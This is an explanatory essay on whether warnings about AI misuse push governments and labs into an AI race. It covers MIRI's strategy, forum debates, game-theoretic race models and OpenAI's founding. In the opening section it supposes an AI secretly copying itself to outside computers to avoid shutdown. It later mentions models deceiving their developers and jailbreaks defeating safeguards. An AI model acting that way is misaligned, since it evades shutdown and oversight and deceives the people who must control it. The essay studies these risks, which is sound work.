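# The fear that warning about AI misuse speeds up an AI race

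## What the worry is and who has voiced it

Warnings about advanced artificial intelligence mostly concern two kinds of disaster, misuse and misalignment. Misuse is when people deliberately use AI to cause harm, such as a terrorist group getting an AI system to help it make a virus. Misalignment is when an AI pursues aims its makers did not intend. In the extreme case, people lose control of it. For example, an AI that a company uses to manage its accounts might secretly copy itself to outside computers so that nobody can switch it off. That would be misalignment even if everyone at the company meant well. Alignment research is the attempt to make AI systems pursue the aims their makers intended.

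Some of the people most afraid of misalignment are reluctant to stress misuse. One reason they give is that a government warned to "keep AI away from bad actors" may decide that the surest way to do so is to build the most powerful AI itself, and soon. Its rivals may reason the same way. The result would be a race, in which each side develops AI faster and less carefully because it fears the other will be first. For example, two companies are racing if each cuts its safety testing from six months to six weeks on hearing that the other is close to a release. A warning meant to make AI safer would then have shortened the time left for alignment research.

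The usual goal in such a race is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do most intellectual work that people do. A single AGI could do the work of both an accountant and a chemist. Superintelligence, a further stage, is AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. It would outperform everyone at science and military planning, as chess programs already do at chess.

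An alignment pessimist, as used here, is someone who thinks superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would probably escape control. The standard example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who in 2000 co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the best-known organization of alignment pessimists. Its original aim was to reach smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because Yudkowsky assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality, but he gave up that assumption within a few years. *The Problem*, MIRI's 2025 statement of its position, calls human extinction the expected outcome if anyone builds superintelligence with something like the field's current understanding.

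### The exchange under MIRI's strategy update

The most direct statement of the worry comes from the comments on MIRI's *2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, posted on 5 January 2024 to LessWrong, a web forum where much of the argument about AI risk takes place. In the post, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, explained that MIRI would now put policy and communications ahead of research. Its staff had lost hope that alignment research would succeed in time, and they had found the public and policymakers more receptive to talk of extinction than expected, especially after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI's new goal was an international agreement among major governments to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI.

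In the comments under MIRI's post, Wei Dai, who had been disputing strategy with the organization since at least 2011, questioned its planned message. He had first raised the question with Yudkowsky on Twitter, where Yudkowsky had written that civilization in its present state would not solve alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work, in part because its institutions cannot tell real alignment work from bogus work. Dai replied that if this is right, policymakers cannot tell that Yudkowsky is right either. He asked why the case for slowing down should rest entirely on alignment being hard when there are other reasons, and linked to a long list of sources of AI risk.

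Dai also worried that an organization whose whole message was that alignment is difficult could lose too much credibility to switch to another message. This would happen if the next few years brought apparent progress on alignment, whether the progress was real or fake in a way most people could not detect.

A commenter called orthonormal answered that MIRI should say what it believes, and that people should trust it less if it turns out to be wrong. Rob Bensinger, who works on communications at MIRI, said he had drafted almost the same reply. He argued that if the difficulty of alignment is the real reason for wanting a halt, MIRI should argue about that difficulty and openly admit that any major progress is a reason to be less sure. He denied that MIRI relied on a single argument. He also thought policymakers could check some useful facts without settling the technical dispute: alignment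 is unsolved, nobody agrees on how to solve it, and many leading researchers see a serious chance of not solving it in time.

Bensinger then asked which other arguments Dai would add. Dai said he tends to talk about how hard philosophy is and the ways "humans aren't safe". For a wider audience, he tentatively suggested saying that even if alignment succeeds, people are not yet wise enough to hold godlike powers.

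Bensinger responded to two entries on Dai's list, one of them about a future where a group with a narrow range of values, such as a religious or ideological movement, ends up in control of AI systems. He thought it very unlikely that humans would control the first superintelligences at all, so he considered it very risky to turn governments' attention from "rogue AI" to "rogue humans using AI". Governments would then misunderstand the situation in a way that encourages racing. Bensinger added that people who think rogue actors could use superintelligence for their own ends should probably think they could do the same themselves, so talk of misuse tends to come with the thought "we're the Good Guys, let's try to outrace the Bad Guys". He wrote that this "could maybe be justified if it were true", but he thought it was false, which made it an especially bad argument.

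### What Bensinger's answer asserts

This short answer contains three claims, and a reader can accept any one of them without the others.

The claim that people will probably not control the first superintelligences is a forecast about technology. Bensinger did not argue for it in the thread; the case for it lies in MIRI's other writing. It matters a great deal for how much weight misuse deserves, because nobody can misuse a superintelligence that nobody can steer. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) describes the same dependence from the other side, under the name "bad principal problem": if the person or group an AI is aligned with wants to do harm, then better alignment makes the harm easier. Put into numbers, someone who gives people a 5 percent chance of controlling the first superintelligence has at most 5 percentage points of catastrophe left to assign to whoever controls it. (The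 5 percent is only an illustration. Bensinger gave no figure.)

Dai thought MIRI was probably overconfident about alignment, and said that nothing he had read justified such certainty so far ahead of time. He put the chance of doom from alignment failure at about one half, and the chance of doom *given* that alignment succeeds at about one half too. He counted the loss of most of the future's potential value as doom, not only extinction. If every alignment failure ends in doom, his total is 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 75 percent, and a third of that comes from worlds where the AI does what its makers wanted. That third includes honest moral mistakes as well as deliberate harm, but it is far too large to leave out of a public message as unimportant.

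Bensinger's forecast is also limited to superintelligences and doesn't apply to weaker systems, which people can steer well enough to do harm. A warning that today's chatbots might help someone make a pathogen could be accurate even if his premises are true, so he would need some other reason to object to it.

That other reason would have to be the psychological and political claim that talk of misuse invites "Good Guys" reasoning. Part of this claim seems sound. If a rogue group could make a superintelligence obey, a well-meaning government probably could too. But a government that accepts this does not have to race. It could conclude that nobody should build a superintelligence, and try to stop everyone, including itself. To prefer racing, it must also believe that winning is more feasible than a general ban, or that it can trust itself with the result. Bensinger predicted that governments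 would tend to prefer racing. He offered no cases or data in the thread, which is normal for a forum comment, so his prediction rests on its plausibility.

Bensinger also concedes that the argument might be justified if it were true, which makes his worry narrower than it may sound. His objection depends on the forecast about control, not on a general rule that nobody should warn about misuse because the warning could have bad effects. A person who thinks control is likely could agree with his reasoning and still warn about misuse.

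Bensinger's reply to the other entry he picked from Dai's list, about people causing ethical disasters with AI they do control, supports this. If AI were easy to use for concrete tasks such as building nanotechnology but hard to use for working out what humanity would want on reflection, his priority would be to "use AI to prevent anyone else from destroying the world with AI". He would not want to lower that plan's chance of success at all in exchange for better odds that the US and the EU would agree in advance to centralize and monitor large computing clusters. So an alignment pessimist at MIRI himself moved from seeking a halt to using the technology first once he assumed that people could steer powerful AI. This is one person's hypothetical, but it fairly illustrates the inference he expects governments to make.

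Dai's suggested message, however, was a poor fit for the objection. "Keep AI from the bad actors" is a misuse framing. It presents the danger mainly as a question of who will hold the technology, so listeners mayConclude that they should hold it themselves. "People are not yet wise enough to hold this" gives them less reason to think so, because it counts them among the unwise. Bensinger was answering the entry about a narrow group taking control, which does sound like a warning about bad actors, and he did not address the broader version in that reply. A busy official might still miss the difference, and might well agree that humans are unsafe while thinking mainly of foreign ones.

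### How blurred the line is

The worry assumes that misuse and misalignment are distinct enough for an audience to absorb one idea without the other. Some writers doubt this distinction. In *Misalignment and misuse*, Grace (2020) sorted disasters by who wanted the bad outcome: the people involved (misuse), the AI but not its creators (misalignment), or nobody in power (accident). She then described Bob, a businessman who buys an AI strategist to save his firm, even though he suspects that if everyone does the same, such systems will control everything in a few hundred years. This case fits all three categories: the AI has aims nobody intended, Bob knowingly chose the outcome, and legislators let it happen by mistake. Grace thought this was a natural way for an economy to destroy the future, rather than an unusual case.

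In a 2024 talk, *Reframing AGI Threat Models*, Richard Ngo proposed dropping the distinction between misuse and misalignment. He observed that speakers at the event disagreed about how many types of AI risk there are, but all included those two.

These doubts are about how to classify events, whereas Bensinger worries about what listeners will do. A government can get the idea that the danger is an enemy with AI even if the categories are unclear. If anything, Bob's case suggests that a speaker could describe the same danger either way, which gives the choice of words more influence over the response.

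### Who holds the worry, and since when

Bensinger wrote as an individual. On his forum profile, he notes that his posts reflect his own views and not necessarily MIRI's, though he adds that they agree about an awful lot. MIRI's formal documents from the same year do mention misuse. The January update called for a halt to last until, among other conditions, people can secure smarter-than-human systems against "malicious or incautious actors". In September, in *Comments on US AISI Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), MIRI welcomed draft US government guidance on misuse and asked for future guidance on accidents and misalignment. This request to broaden the guidance is evidence against the idea that MIRI wanted officials to hear nothing about misuse.

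In September 2025, Bensinger returned to the theme in a list of the points on which MIRI most wants agreement. One was whether rogue AI, "and not just misuse", is a serious part of the risk.

Bensinger had already set out the worry in the discussion of the January update when Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay series *Situational Awareness*, the best-known public call for a US government AGI project, appeared in June 2024. The worry arose from a question about MIRI's own publicity, not as a reaction to those essays, to which Bensinger published a response on 6 June. MIRI had just decided to address governments, and by May 2024 its stated communications objective was to convince major powers to shut down frontier AI development worldwide. Those powers are also the best placed to race, so a message they misread could do more harm than no message.

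### The causal chain

For a warning about misuse to have the effect Bensinger feared, several things have to happen in order:

1. Someone tells the public or a government that the main danger of advanced AI is bad people using it.
2. The audience comes to believe that safety depends on who holds the technology, and that it should be "us". It could instead conclude that nobody should.
3. The government acts on that belief, for instance by funding a national project or by clearing obstacles for its own companies. Tighter security or restrictions on dangerous uses would answer the same fear without any racing.
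4. The action brings powerful AI sooner than it would otherwise have come, either directly or because rivals respond. If companies are already going as fast as they can, the added speed may be small.
5. Alignment researchers have less time before the first superintelligence. This fails if the leading country gains enough of a lead to slow down near the end, and uses it.

The last step is a catastrophe only if the pessimists are right about alignment. Someone who expects alignment to be easy could accept the other four steps and regard the lost time as a minor loss. At every step, the relevant comparison is with what governments would have done if they had heard a different warning, or none. States have commercial and military reasons to want powerful AI regardless of any warnings, so a government joining a race after people have talked about misuse does not by itself show that the talk was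 the cause.

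## How fear of misuse becomes a reason to race

Bensinger names a temptation in his "Good Guys" remark but doesn't explain the reasoning behind it. Simeon Campos, posting as simeon_c, had explained it nine months earlier in *The Cruel Trade-Off Between AI Misuse and AI X-risk Concerns* (2023). He argued that an organization that could build AGI should race if it worries mostly about misuse and believes it is the most ethical of the contenders. That is bad news for anyone who worries about "accidents", his word for misalignment.

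Campos took no position on which danger is more likely. He wrote the post quickly, after a conversation in which someone had not found the point obvious, and he was more confident in the general claim than in the details.

### Campos's trade-off

Campos saw several ways the fear of misuse could lead to a race. The most direct is that whoever controls AGI would have unprecedented power over everyone else, so an owner with bad intentions could wipe everyone else out or set up a lasting dictatorship. The head of a lab who distrusts a competitor's chief executive will therefore want to reach AGI first, and so will an American official who distrusts China.

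Fear of misuse of weaker, widely available AI systems can also lead to a race. If these systems let ordinary users make bioweapons or launch massive cyberattacks, there could be a period when a great many people can kill everyone and nobody can yet stop them. A lab that considers itself responsible would hurry to build a "defensive AGI" before then, to deter attackers and watch for them.

Campos also pointed to jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model past its safeguards. Developers struggle to prevent them, so any model released to the public can be misused. He concluded that a lab worried about misuse should release only as much as it needs to pay its bills, and develop as fast as possible in private.

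The argument from control is the strongest of these. The jailbreak argument mainly supports secrecy, since a lab could release little and also develop slowly. It supports speed only if AGI, once built, ends the exposure, which is the defensive argument again. That argument is weakened because the research that produces the defense also produces models that others will soon copy. Still, the defensive argument depends only on the threat from terrorists, not on a rival country or company, so a government that had heard nothing about China could reach the same conclusion.

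According to Campos, the main harm of racing is that it leaves developers less time. Developers in a hurry fix problems in the easiest way that works, such as fine-tuning (a short round of extra training that changes a model's behavior). They don't stop to find out what is going on inside the model, which matters most if it might be deceiving them, and they do less testing for such deception. Campos thought this was a bigger problem for preventing accidents than for preventing misuse, because a lab can reduce misuse by restricting who can use a model, but those restrictions don't help if the model itself is the problem.

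He added the caveat that, apart from moving faster, most proposed measures address both misuse and misalignment. These include audits, licenses, keeping models closed, controlling computing power, and making models harder to jailbreak. A government that responds to misuse warnings with licenses has therefore helped the alignment pessimists too. The overlap is imperfect, since an auditor looking for misuse checks whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, while one looking for misalignment checks whether it has hidden aims. Still, a misuse warning can do both good and harm, and the pessimist has to show that the harm from added speed outweighs the benefit of added oversight.

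### Enmity and the race to the bottom

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) expressed part of this reasoning mathematically ten years before Campos's post. Carl Shulman contributed to the paper while he was a research fellow at MIRI, according to MIRI's *New Paper* notice, so the idea had long been circulating near the organization when Bensinger wrote his comment.

In the model, several teams compete to build the first true AI. Each has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a ceiling μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. For example, a team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6 scores 0.3 and loses to a team with capability 0.7 and safety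 0.2, which scores 0.5. The less capable team wins by taking more risk, and the chance of disaster is 80 percent instead of 40.

Each team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e, or enmity, is how much worse the team thinks it is for a rival to win than to win itself. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who builds the AI, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's working AI as bad as a disaster. A warning that some country or company would use AI to oppress people amounts to a claim that e is high.

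Armstrong and colleagues then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing only its own. The simplest case has two teams, neither of which knows its own capability or the other's. If both have safety s, and one cuts its safety by a small amount x, its chance of winning rises by x/μ. Each extra win is worth s × e to it. But it would have won half the time anyway, and the added risk in those wins lowers its expected payoff by x/2. Cutting safety stops benefiting the team when s = μ/(2e).

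With μ = 1 and full enmity, both teams therefore settle at s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With enmity of 0.5 they settle at full safety. The other cases need more algebra, but the paper's formulas give these chances of disaster for two teams with μ = 1:

| What each team knows | Enmity 1 | Enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 56% |
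| Everyone's capability | 67% | 42% |

Less enmity means less danger in every row. Using a later model, *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) found that a country that is behind waits until it has caught up before using a risky technology, unless the rivals are highly hostile and it is close behind the leader.

Adding teams usually makes a race more dangerous too. With five teams, full enmity and no information, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 80 percent, because a team that will probably lose gives up little by making a win less safe. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2020 count of 72 AGI research programs in 37 countries, though very few of them could afford to compete at the frontier.

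The table also shows that teams are safest when they know nothing about their own or their rivals' capabilities, which surprised Armstrong and colleagues. A team that learns it is weak has reason to take more risks, and so do two teams that learn they are level, because a small lead could decide the race. This doesn't always hold in later work. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) found that information about rivals can raise the risk but can also lower it, because countries may learn that they are far apart and relax.

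*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) came close to the opposite conclusion. In its model, two firms watch each other and can speed up or slow down at any moment. If a firm can hide its progress for a while, it can build a bigger lead before the other responds, which makes mutual restraint harder to sustain. The teams in the 2013 model choose only once and can't respond to each other, so knowing about their rivals' progress can only tempt them to take more risk. Real competitors do respond, so the later result seems the better guide to whether secrecy is safe. That matters for the lab Campos described, which is worried about misuse and develops quickly and in secret.

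*Racing to the Precipice* has two other limits that bear on the worry about misuse. It caps enmity at 1, although the paper notes that some teams might hate each other enough to prefer a disaster to a rival's victory. It also leaves out the option of not building the AI, since every team is already in the race and chooses only how careful to be.

### A worked example

A simpler calculation, using invented numbers, can include that missing option. Suppose a country can race, hold back (develop AI more carefully), or take part in a general halt. If the country wins with an AI that does what the country wants, the outcome is worth 1. If a rival wins with an AI that does what the rival wants, the outcome is worth 1 − e. A misaligned AI is worth 0 whoever builds it, and a halt is worth 0.5.

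Racing gives the country a 0.8 chance of finishing first, and holding back a 0.4 chance. Call the chance that alignment works a_R if the country races and a_H if it holds back. Racing is then worth

a_R × [0.8 + 0.2 × (1 − e)] = a_R(1 − 0.2e),

and holding back is worth

a_H × [0.4 + 0.6 × (1 − e)] = a_H(1 − 0.6e).

Fear of misuse by a rival raises e. Fear of misalignment lowers a_R and a_H.

| Beliefs | e | a_R | a_H | Racing | Holding back | Halt |
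|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dreads the rival, expects alignment to work | 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.95 | **0.70** | 0.44 | 0.50 |
| Tolerates the rival, expects alignment to work | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.83 | **0.89** | 0.50 |
| Dreads the rival, expects alignment to fail | 0.9 | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.016 | 0.046 | **0.50** |

The top row shows Campos's misuse-minded actor, which races even though it knows that racing triples the risk of misalignment, from 5 to 15 percent, because a rival's victory would be nearly as bad as losing control. In the next row, only the actor's opinion of the rival has changed, and holding back is the better choice. With these chances of alignment, the switch comes at e = 0.25, so even a fairly mild dislike is enough to favor racing. A country should race if it values a rival's success at less than three quarters of its own.

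The bottom row shows the alignment pessimist, who fears the rival just as much but still wants a halt. So the harm Bensinger feared comes from hearing about misuse while still assuming that alignment will probably work. An audience that fully accepted the warnings about both misuse and misalignment would want a halt.

The value of 1 for the country's own victory reflects Campos's other condition, that the actor thinks itself the most ethical contender. If the country trusted itself no more than its rival and valued either victory at 0.1, then with the alignment chances in the top row, racing would be worth 0.085, holding back 0.095, and the halt still 0.5. Dai's message that people are not yet wise enough lowers the value the country places on either side's victory, while a misuse framing lowers only the value it places on the rival's.

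The choice also depends on how much caution reduces the chance of winning. In the top row, racing stops being the best choice if holding back leaves the country a little over a 70 percent chance, instead of 40. Scott Alexander's essay *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules would reduce America's chance only slightly. He estimated that America had ten times China's computing power, and that the rules would barely shrink this lead. If he is right, even an American official who dreads a Chinese victory can accept the rules. The same official might refuse them if the two countries had equal computing power.

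### Why a pessimist might race anyway

Without the halt, the pessimist's case against racing is much weaker. In the bottom row, holding back still beats racing, but only because care raises the chance of alignment from 2 to 10 percent. If care raised it only to 2.5 percent, racing would be worth about 0.016 and holding back about 0.012, so the pessimist should race despite a 98 percent chance of losing control of the AI.

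This is because only the ratio between the two chances matters when there are just these two options. At e = 0.9, care has to multiply the chance of alignment by about 1.8 before holding back is worthwhile, whether the starting point is 2 percent or 50. Someone who thinks alignment is very unlikely can therefore still choose to race, if they think more time would raise the chance by less than that factor.

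*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches an extreme version of this result in a formal model of the AGI race. A catastrophe that would hit every player equally doesn't affect the choice between moving first and waiting, so the players race however large it is. Likewise, in the worked example, racing is better at any enmity above zero when a_R and a_H are equal.

*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) reconstructs a conversation in which Katja Grace's friends make this argument. They grant that racing will very likely end in death, but say that if there is a "sliver of hope" of surviving, and the other side will build the AI regardless, then everything depends on who wins if people do survive. Grace replies that an actor can also use the time to make the *other* side's AI safer, since safety research can spread.

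Grace tested this in a spreadsheet model with assumptions that seem to favor racing. Unaligned AGI has only a 7 percent chance of causing doom and another 7 percent chance of locking in something mediocre. The opponent puts everything into speed and has somewhat worse values. If the careful side puts everything into safety, its chance of winning falls from 50 percent to zero, but half of its safety work carries over to the opponent. Putting everything into safety is still the best choice in the model, because it is better for the opponent to win with half of that safety work than for the careful side to win with none. Grace thought the model was probably not very good, and the result depends heavily on the opponent using the research. The worked example leaves out the transfer of safety work, so it overstates the case for racing wherever that work spreads easily.

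*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) gives a fair account of the argument that delay does little to help alignment, but rejects its conclusion. On this argument, alignment researchers need powerful systems to study, since results on weak ones may not carry over. Powerful systems may also do much of the alignment research themselves. If so, slower AI development also slows alignment research, and a_H stays close to a_R.

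Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argued that racing undermines safety in several ways. If it doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of systems, so they will have learned less by the time AI reaches each level of capability. Competition also draws people and computers away from safety work. Much of that work consists of testing whether a system is dangerous, which is of little use if competition keeps the developer from stopping when the answer is yes. Laws and treaties also take time, which AI progress can't shorten by much.

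These answers make it likely that delay helps somewhat, but they don't show that it nearly doubles the chance of success, as the worked example requires at high enmity. Pessimists disagree about how much delay would help. Yudkowsky's remark that civilization would fail at alignment even with 30 to 50 years of hard work suggests that a modest delay would achieve very little. In the example, racing is the better choice for someone who believes that, dreads the rival, and sees no prospect of a halt.

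The choice therefore depends on how likely a halt is. Suppose, in that last case, that a country tries for a halt and holds back if the attempt fails. Trying then beats racing if it has even about a 1 percent chance of success, because a halt is worth so much more than any other outcome. Optimists would need a higher chance of success to prefer trying over racing. In *An AI Race With China Can Be Better Than Not Racing*, niplav (2024) ran a simulation in which AI destroys humanity's future with a probability of 10 percent if the US wins the race and 20 percent if China does. If the US drops out and only China continues, the probability is 15 percent.

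To niplav's surprise, racing scored slightly higher than dropping out, at 0.75 against 0.72, on a scale where AI built by an international consortium is worth 1. Campaigning for the consortium scored just below racing if it had a 10 percent chance of success, and above it at 20 percent. The inputs are guesses, as niplav admitted. But the simulation assumes very little enmity, valuing a safe Chinese victory at 0.8 and an American one at 0.95. When the only alternative was to give up, a small preference for one's own side was enough to favor racing.

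### Whether a halt can hold

No country can bring about a general halt alone, and people who favor racing often say that this is reason enough to race. They describe the situation as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by defecting whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither did. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrated this view with payoffs of 3 each if neither side races, 2 each if both do, and 4 against 0 if only one does. They then lowered the payoff for a mutual race to 1, to reflect its dangers. Racing is still each side's best choice whatever the other does, since 4 beats 3 and 1 beats 0. Their argument against racing therefore depends on the claim that a country can influence whether its rival races. They left open what a country should do if its rival were certain to race.

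The game changes only if racing can be worse than losing, or winning alone worse than a mutual halt. Grace showed this with a game in which building AI costs 1, a lone builder takes 10 from the other side, and doom costs everyone 10. With a 50 percent chance of doom, a lone builder expects to lose 1 and the other side expects to lose 10. If both build, each expects to lose 6, and if neither does, nobody loses anything. Each side therefore does best by doing whatever the other does. With the same payoffs, building is always better when the chance of doom is below 45 percent and never better when it is above 90 percent. Grace stressed that she made up the numbers. Four years later, in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) still made the underlying point that it is not clear that going fast is good "even selfishly".

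Game theorists call this kind of game a stag hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, but each will settle for a rabbit if unsure that the other will turn up. The forum post *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026) calculates when mutual restraint becomes stable. If doom is nine times as bad as victory is good, the chance of doom must be above 10 percent. The harm from losing the race doesn't affect that threshold, because a side that is sure the other will hold back weighs only victory against doom.

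This result assumes that each side is sure the other will hold back, which makes enmity seem less important than it is. Suppose the chance of doom in the same game is 20 percent. If losing is as bad as winning is good, a side should hold back when it is at least 44 percent confident that the other will too. If losing is five times as bad, it needs to be at least 71 percent confident. So a misuse framing can weaken a halt without making it irrational, because it raises the trust a halt requires and gives each side a reason to trust the other less.

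Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built these ideas into a direct successor to the 2013 model. A safe win is again worth 1 and a rival's safe win 1 − W, where W plays the part of enmity. But losing control now costs C, which can be far more than 1, so a disaster can be much worse than a rival's triumph. States choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing, with none. For two evenly matched states that care only about winning (W = 1), and with little doubt about how to build superintelligence, the paper's formulas give three outcomes:

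- If C is below about 1.6, both race.
- Between about 1.6 and 8.9, each pauses if it trusts the other to pause.
- Above 8.9, each pauses even if the other races.

If W falls to 0.7, the thresholds drop to about 0.8 and 5.9. Reducing enmity therefore makes a pause easier, and so does convincing states that losing control would be terrible. When the states are unevenly matched, the leader can also pause while the country behind it races to overtake. The model favors pausing in one way, by assuming that a state that pauses runs no risk and can still win. An alignment pessimist would want to know how long such a pause has to last.

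Fudenberg and Koh found a similar pattern for companies. They wrote after Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had called in September 2026 for "pacing the frontier", meaning slower progress in AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. In their model, a shared disaster becomes possible once the leading AI gets ahead of what safety research can handle. When the risk is low, the firms race. At middling risk they may either race or pace themselves, and at high risk they always pace themselves. Faster safety research also favors pacing, which fits the worked example, where restraint is worthwhile when the extra time improves safety. Each firm in the model cares only about its own future profits, so pacing doesn't depend on goodwill.

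All these models assume that players take the risk of disaster into account, if not always correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested people instead, in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They paired participants to play a game where a Safe move advanced a player by 1 step and an Unsafe move by 1.5. Unsafe moves also paid more immediately, but increased the player's own risk of a setback at the end, up to 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

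The researchers had predicted that players facing a higher maximum would play more safely. They found no significant difference between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and the players' general appetite for risk didn't predict their choices either. The best predictor was the opponent's previous move. Players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen it. Falling behind also seemed to make them more likely to choose Unsafe, though that effect was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis.

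These patterns come from analyses that Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned in advance. A setback in the game harmed only the player who took the risk, whereas a misaligned superintelligence would harm everyone. Players with a little money at stake are also in a very different position from governments. Even so, if officials react at all like these players, news that a rival is pulling ahead may influence them more than a higher estimate of the danger.

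## Whether warnings about misalignment lead to racing too

Alignment pessimists have much less reason to avoid talk of misuse if their own warnings also lead to racing. Critics have accused them of this for some time. Salon's *AI doomers have warned of the tech-pocalypse* (2024) counted people who warn of extinction among the AI industry's biggest champions. Ben Landau-Taylor, an analyst of industrial economics, makes the fullest version of the charge, which he had raised with MIRI's then head in 2013.

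### Landau-Taylor's charge

In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor (2025) argued that people who warn about superintelligence also spread the belief that it is achievable and supremely powerful, and that some listeners will then want to build it.

His history begins with DeepMind, the AI company that Google later bought. Its first investor, Peter Thiel, was a MIRI donor who met DeepMind's founder at a MIRI event. OpenAI followed in 2015, months after Elon Musk and the researcher Ilya Sutskever signed an open letter on AI safety at a conference about AI risk. In 2021, Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing ideas about alignment. Starting in 2015, the effective altruism movement, many of whose donors and researchers worried about AI, also invited the labs to recruit at its conferences.

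Much of this concerns money, introductions and jobs, which would have helped the labs whatever anyone said in public. OpenAI is the clearest case where the warning itself may have motivated the founders.

In the 2013 conversation, Landau-Taylor asked two leaders of the movement why raising awareness would help, given that it could inspire people to speed up the research. Both already knew the argument and agreed that this might happen. By his account, neither gave a reason to think the benefits would outweigh that risk. He admits that he had pictured something like the Space Race, with credible foreign projects, but the actual race was between American companies seeking profit. Such companies can race even if no one issues warnings.

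Landau-Taylor expected governments to react as the entrepreneurs had. He wrote that if campaigners convince the US government that AI is the key to humanity's future and "too dangerous to be left to private companies", the government will drive research for military purposes, as it has with every important new technology for a hundred years. He stated this as a general rule without going through the cases. The message he imagined also differs from MIRI's. It is about who should control AI, so a government can accept it and then start building AI itself. MIRI argues that superintelligence is too dangerous for anyone to build. Officials may confuse the two messages, but they would be adding the question of ownership themselves.

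In *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, Landau-Taylor thinks American institutions are declining, so a delay could put AGI in the hands of a less competent government. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy accepted some of his criticism but defended slowing down, replying that dangerous AI would probably cause smaller disasters first and that slower development gives people more time to learn from them. The reply is a good defense of delay, but it doesn't address whether warnings cause any delay.

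On LessWrong, a commenter on Landau-Taylor's essay doubted that there could be a single safety plan, since more and more people are noticing AI's progress and will react in different ways. This growing awareness also weakens the forecast about governments. In 2013, the idea that AI might soon become immensely powerful came largely from people who feared it. By 2025, officials could get the same idea from AI products, so they learned less from another warning.

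### What OpenAI's founders feared

The founders' emails became public through Musk's lawsuit against Sam Altman, his co-founder. In an email of 25 May 2015, included in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote that almost definitely no one could stop humanity from developing AI. In that case, he wrote, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". A month later, he described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment". He thought a future in which many people held the technology seemed the safest, and Musk agreed.

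OpenAI's founders gave the public similar reasons. The launch statement said AI should be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely" (quoted in MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI*, 2015). *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) quotes Musk as saying that "the best defense against the misuse of AI" was for as many people as possible to have it. When an interviewer asked whether this would empower a "Dr. Evil", Altman said that many AIs would probably stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a bad actor who had the only one.

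This is a misuse framing, although its authors wanted to spread the technology rather than keep it from people. It also coincided with a push for speed. In February 2016, Musk asked for a "high sense of urgency" and a significant result within six to nine months. Three days later, he wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress" and that its victory would be very bad news because of its "one mind to rule the world philosophy".

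Landau-Taylor is probably right that warnings about misalignment came first. According to the forum post *OpenAI makes humanity less safe*, arguments from people like Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom persuaded Musk to worry about AI. Altman also starts his first email with the question of stopping AI altogether, not with a complaint about Google. But to go from alarm to starting a new lab, the founders also had to believe that nobody could prevent AI and that Google was the wrong company to have it.

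### Yudkowsky's complaint

In a 2021 tweet, Yudkowsky wrote that OpenAI's launch had a "huge negative impact", and that everything else the people involved did with their lives was a rounding error by comparison. He also blamed the launch for damaging a "nascent spirit of cooperation". LessWrong users debated the tweet in *How to think about and deal with OpenAI*.

Yudkowsky explained himself at more length in a 2023 interview with the podcast Bankless, posted as *Full Transcript*. When Musk attended the conference on AI risk, Yudkowsky hoped that powerful people were finally noticing the danger. He said the result was OpenAI, "fairly nearly the worst possible way of doing anything". In his view, the problem was that nobody knows how to build AI safely, and never "what if secret elites get AI?" Musk had once compared AI to summoning a demon, and in Yudkowsky's telling, Musk's solution was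 to put a summoning circle in every household. Yudkowsky thought Musk chose openness and acceleration so that his friends would stop calling him a Luddite.

Yudkowsky blames the question of who would hold AI, together with openness and speed, and not the warning that had alarmed Musk. He has an obvious interest in this account, since he was one of the people giving the warning. The emails support him on ownership, but the remark about Luddites is his own reading of Musk's motives.

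He came closer to Landau-Taylor's position elsewhere in the interview. He expected that the interview would probably do more harm than good, because listeners would come away with clever ideas of their own. He said that "Don't make things worse" isn't much of a message when you are drawing people's attention to the field at all. He also said that anyone hoping for a political solution had not understood the technical problem. A listener who believes that superintelligence is coming and that politics can't stop it holds a view close to Altman's in May 2015. MIRI later called for a halt, which at least gives that listener something else to support.

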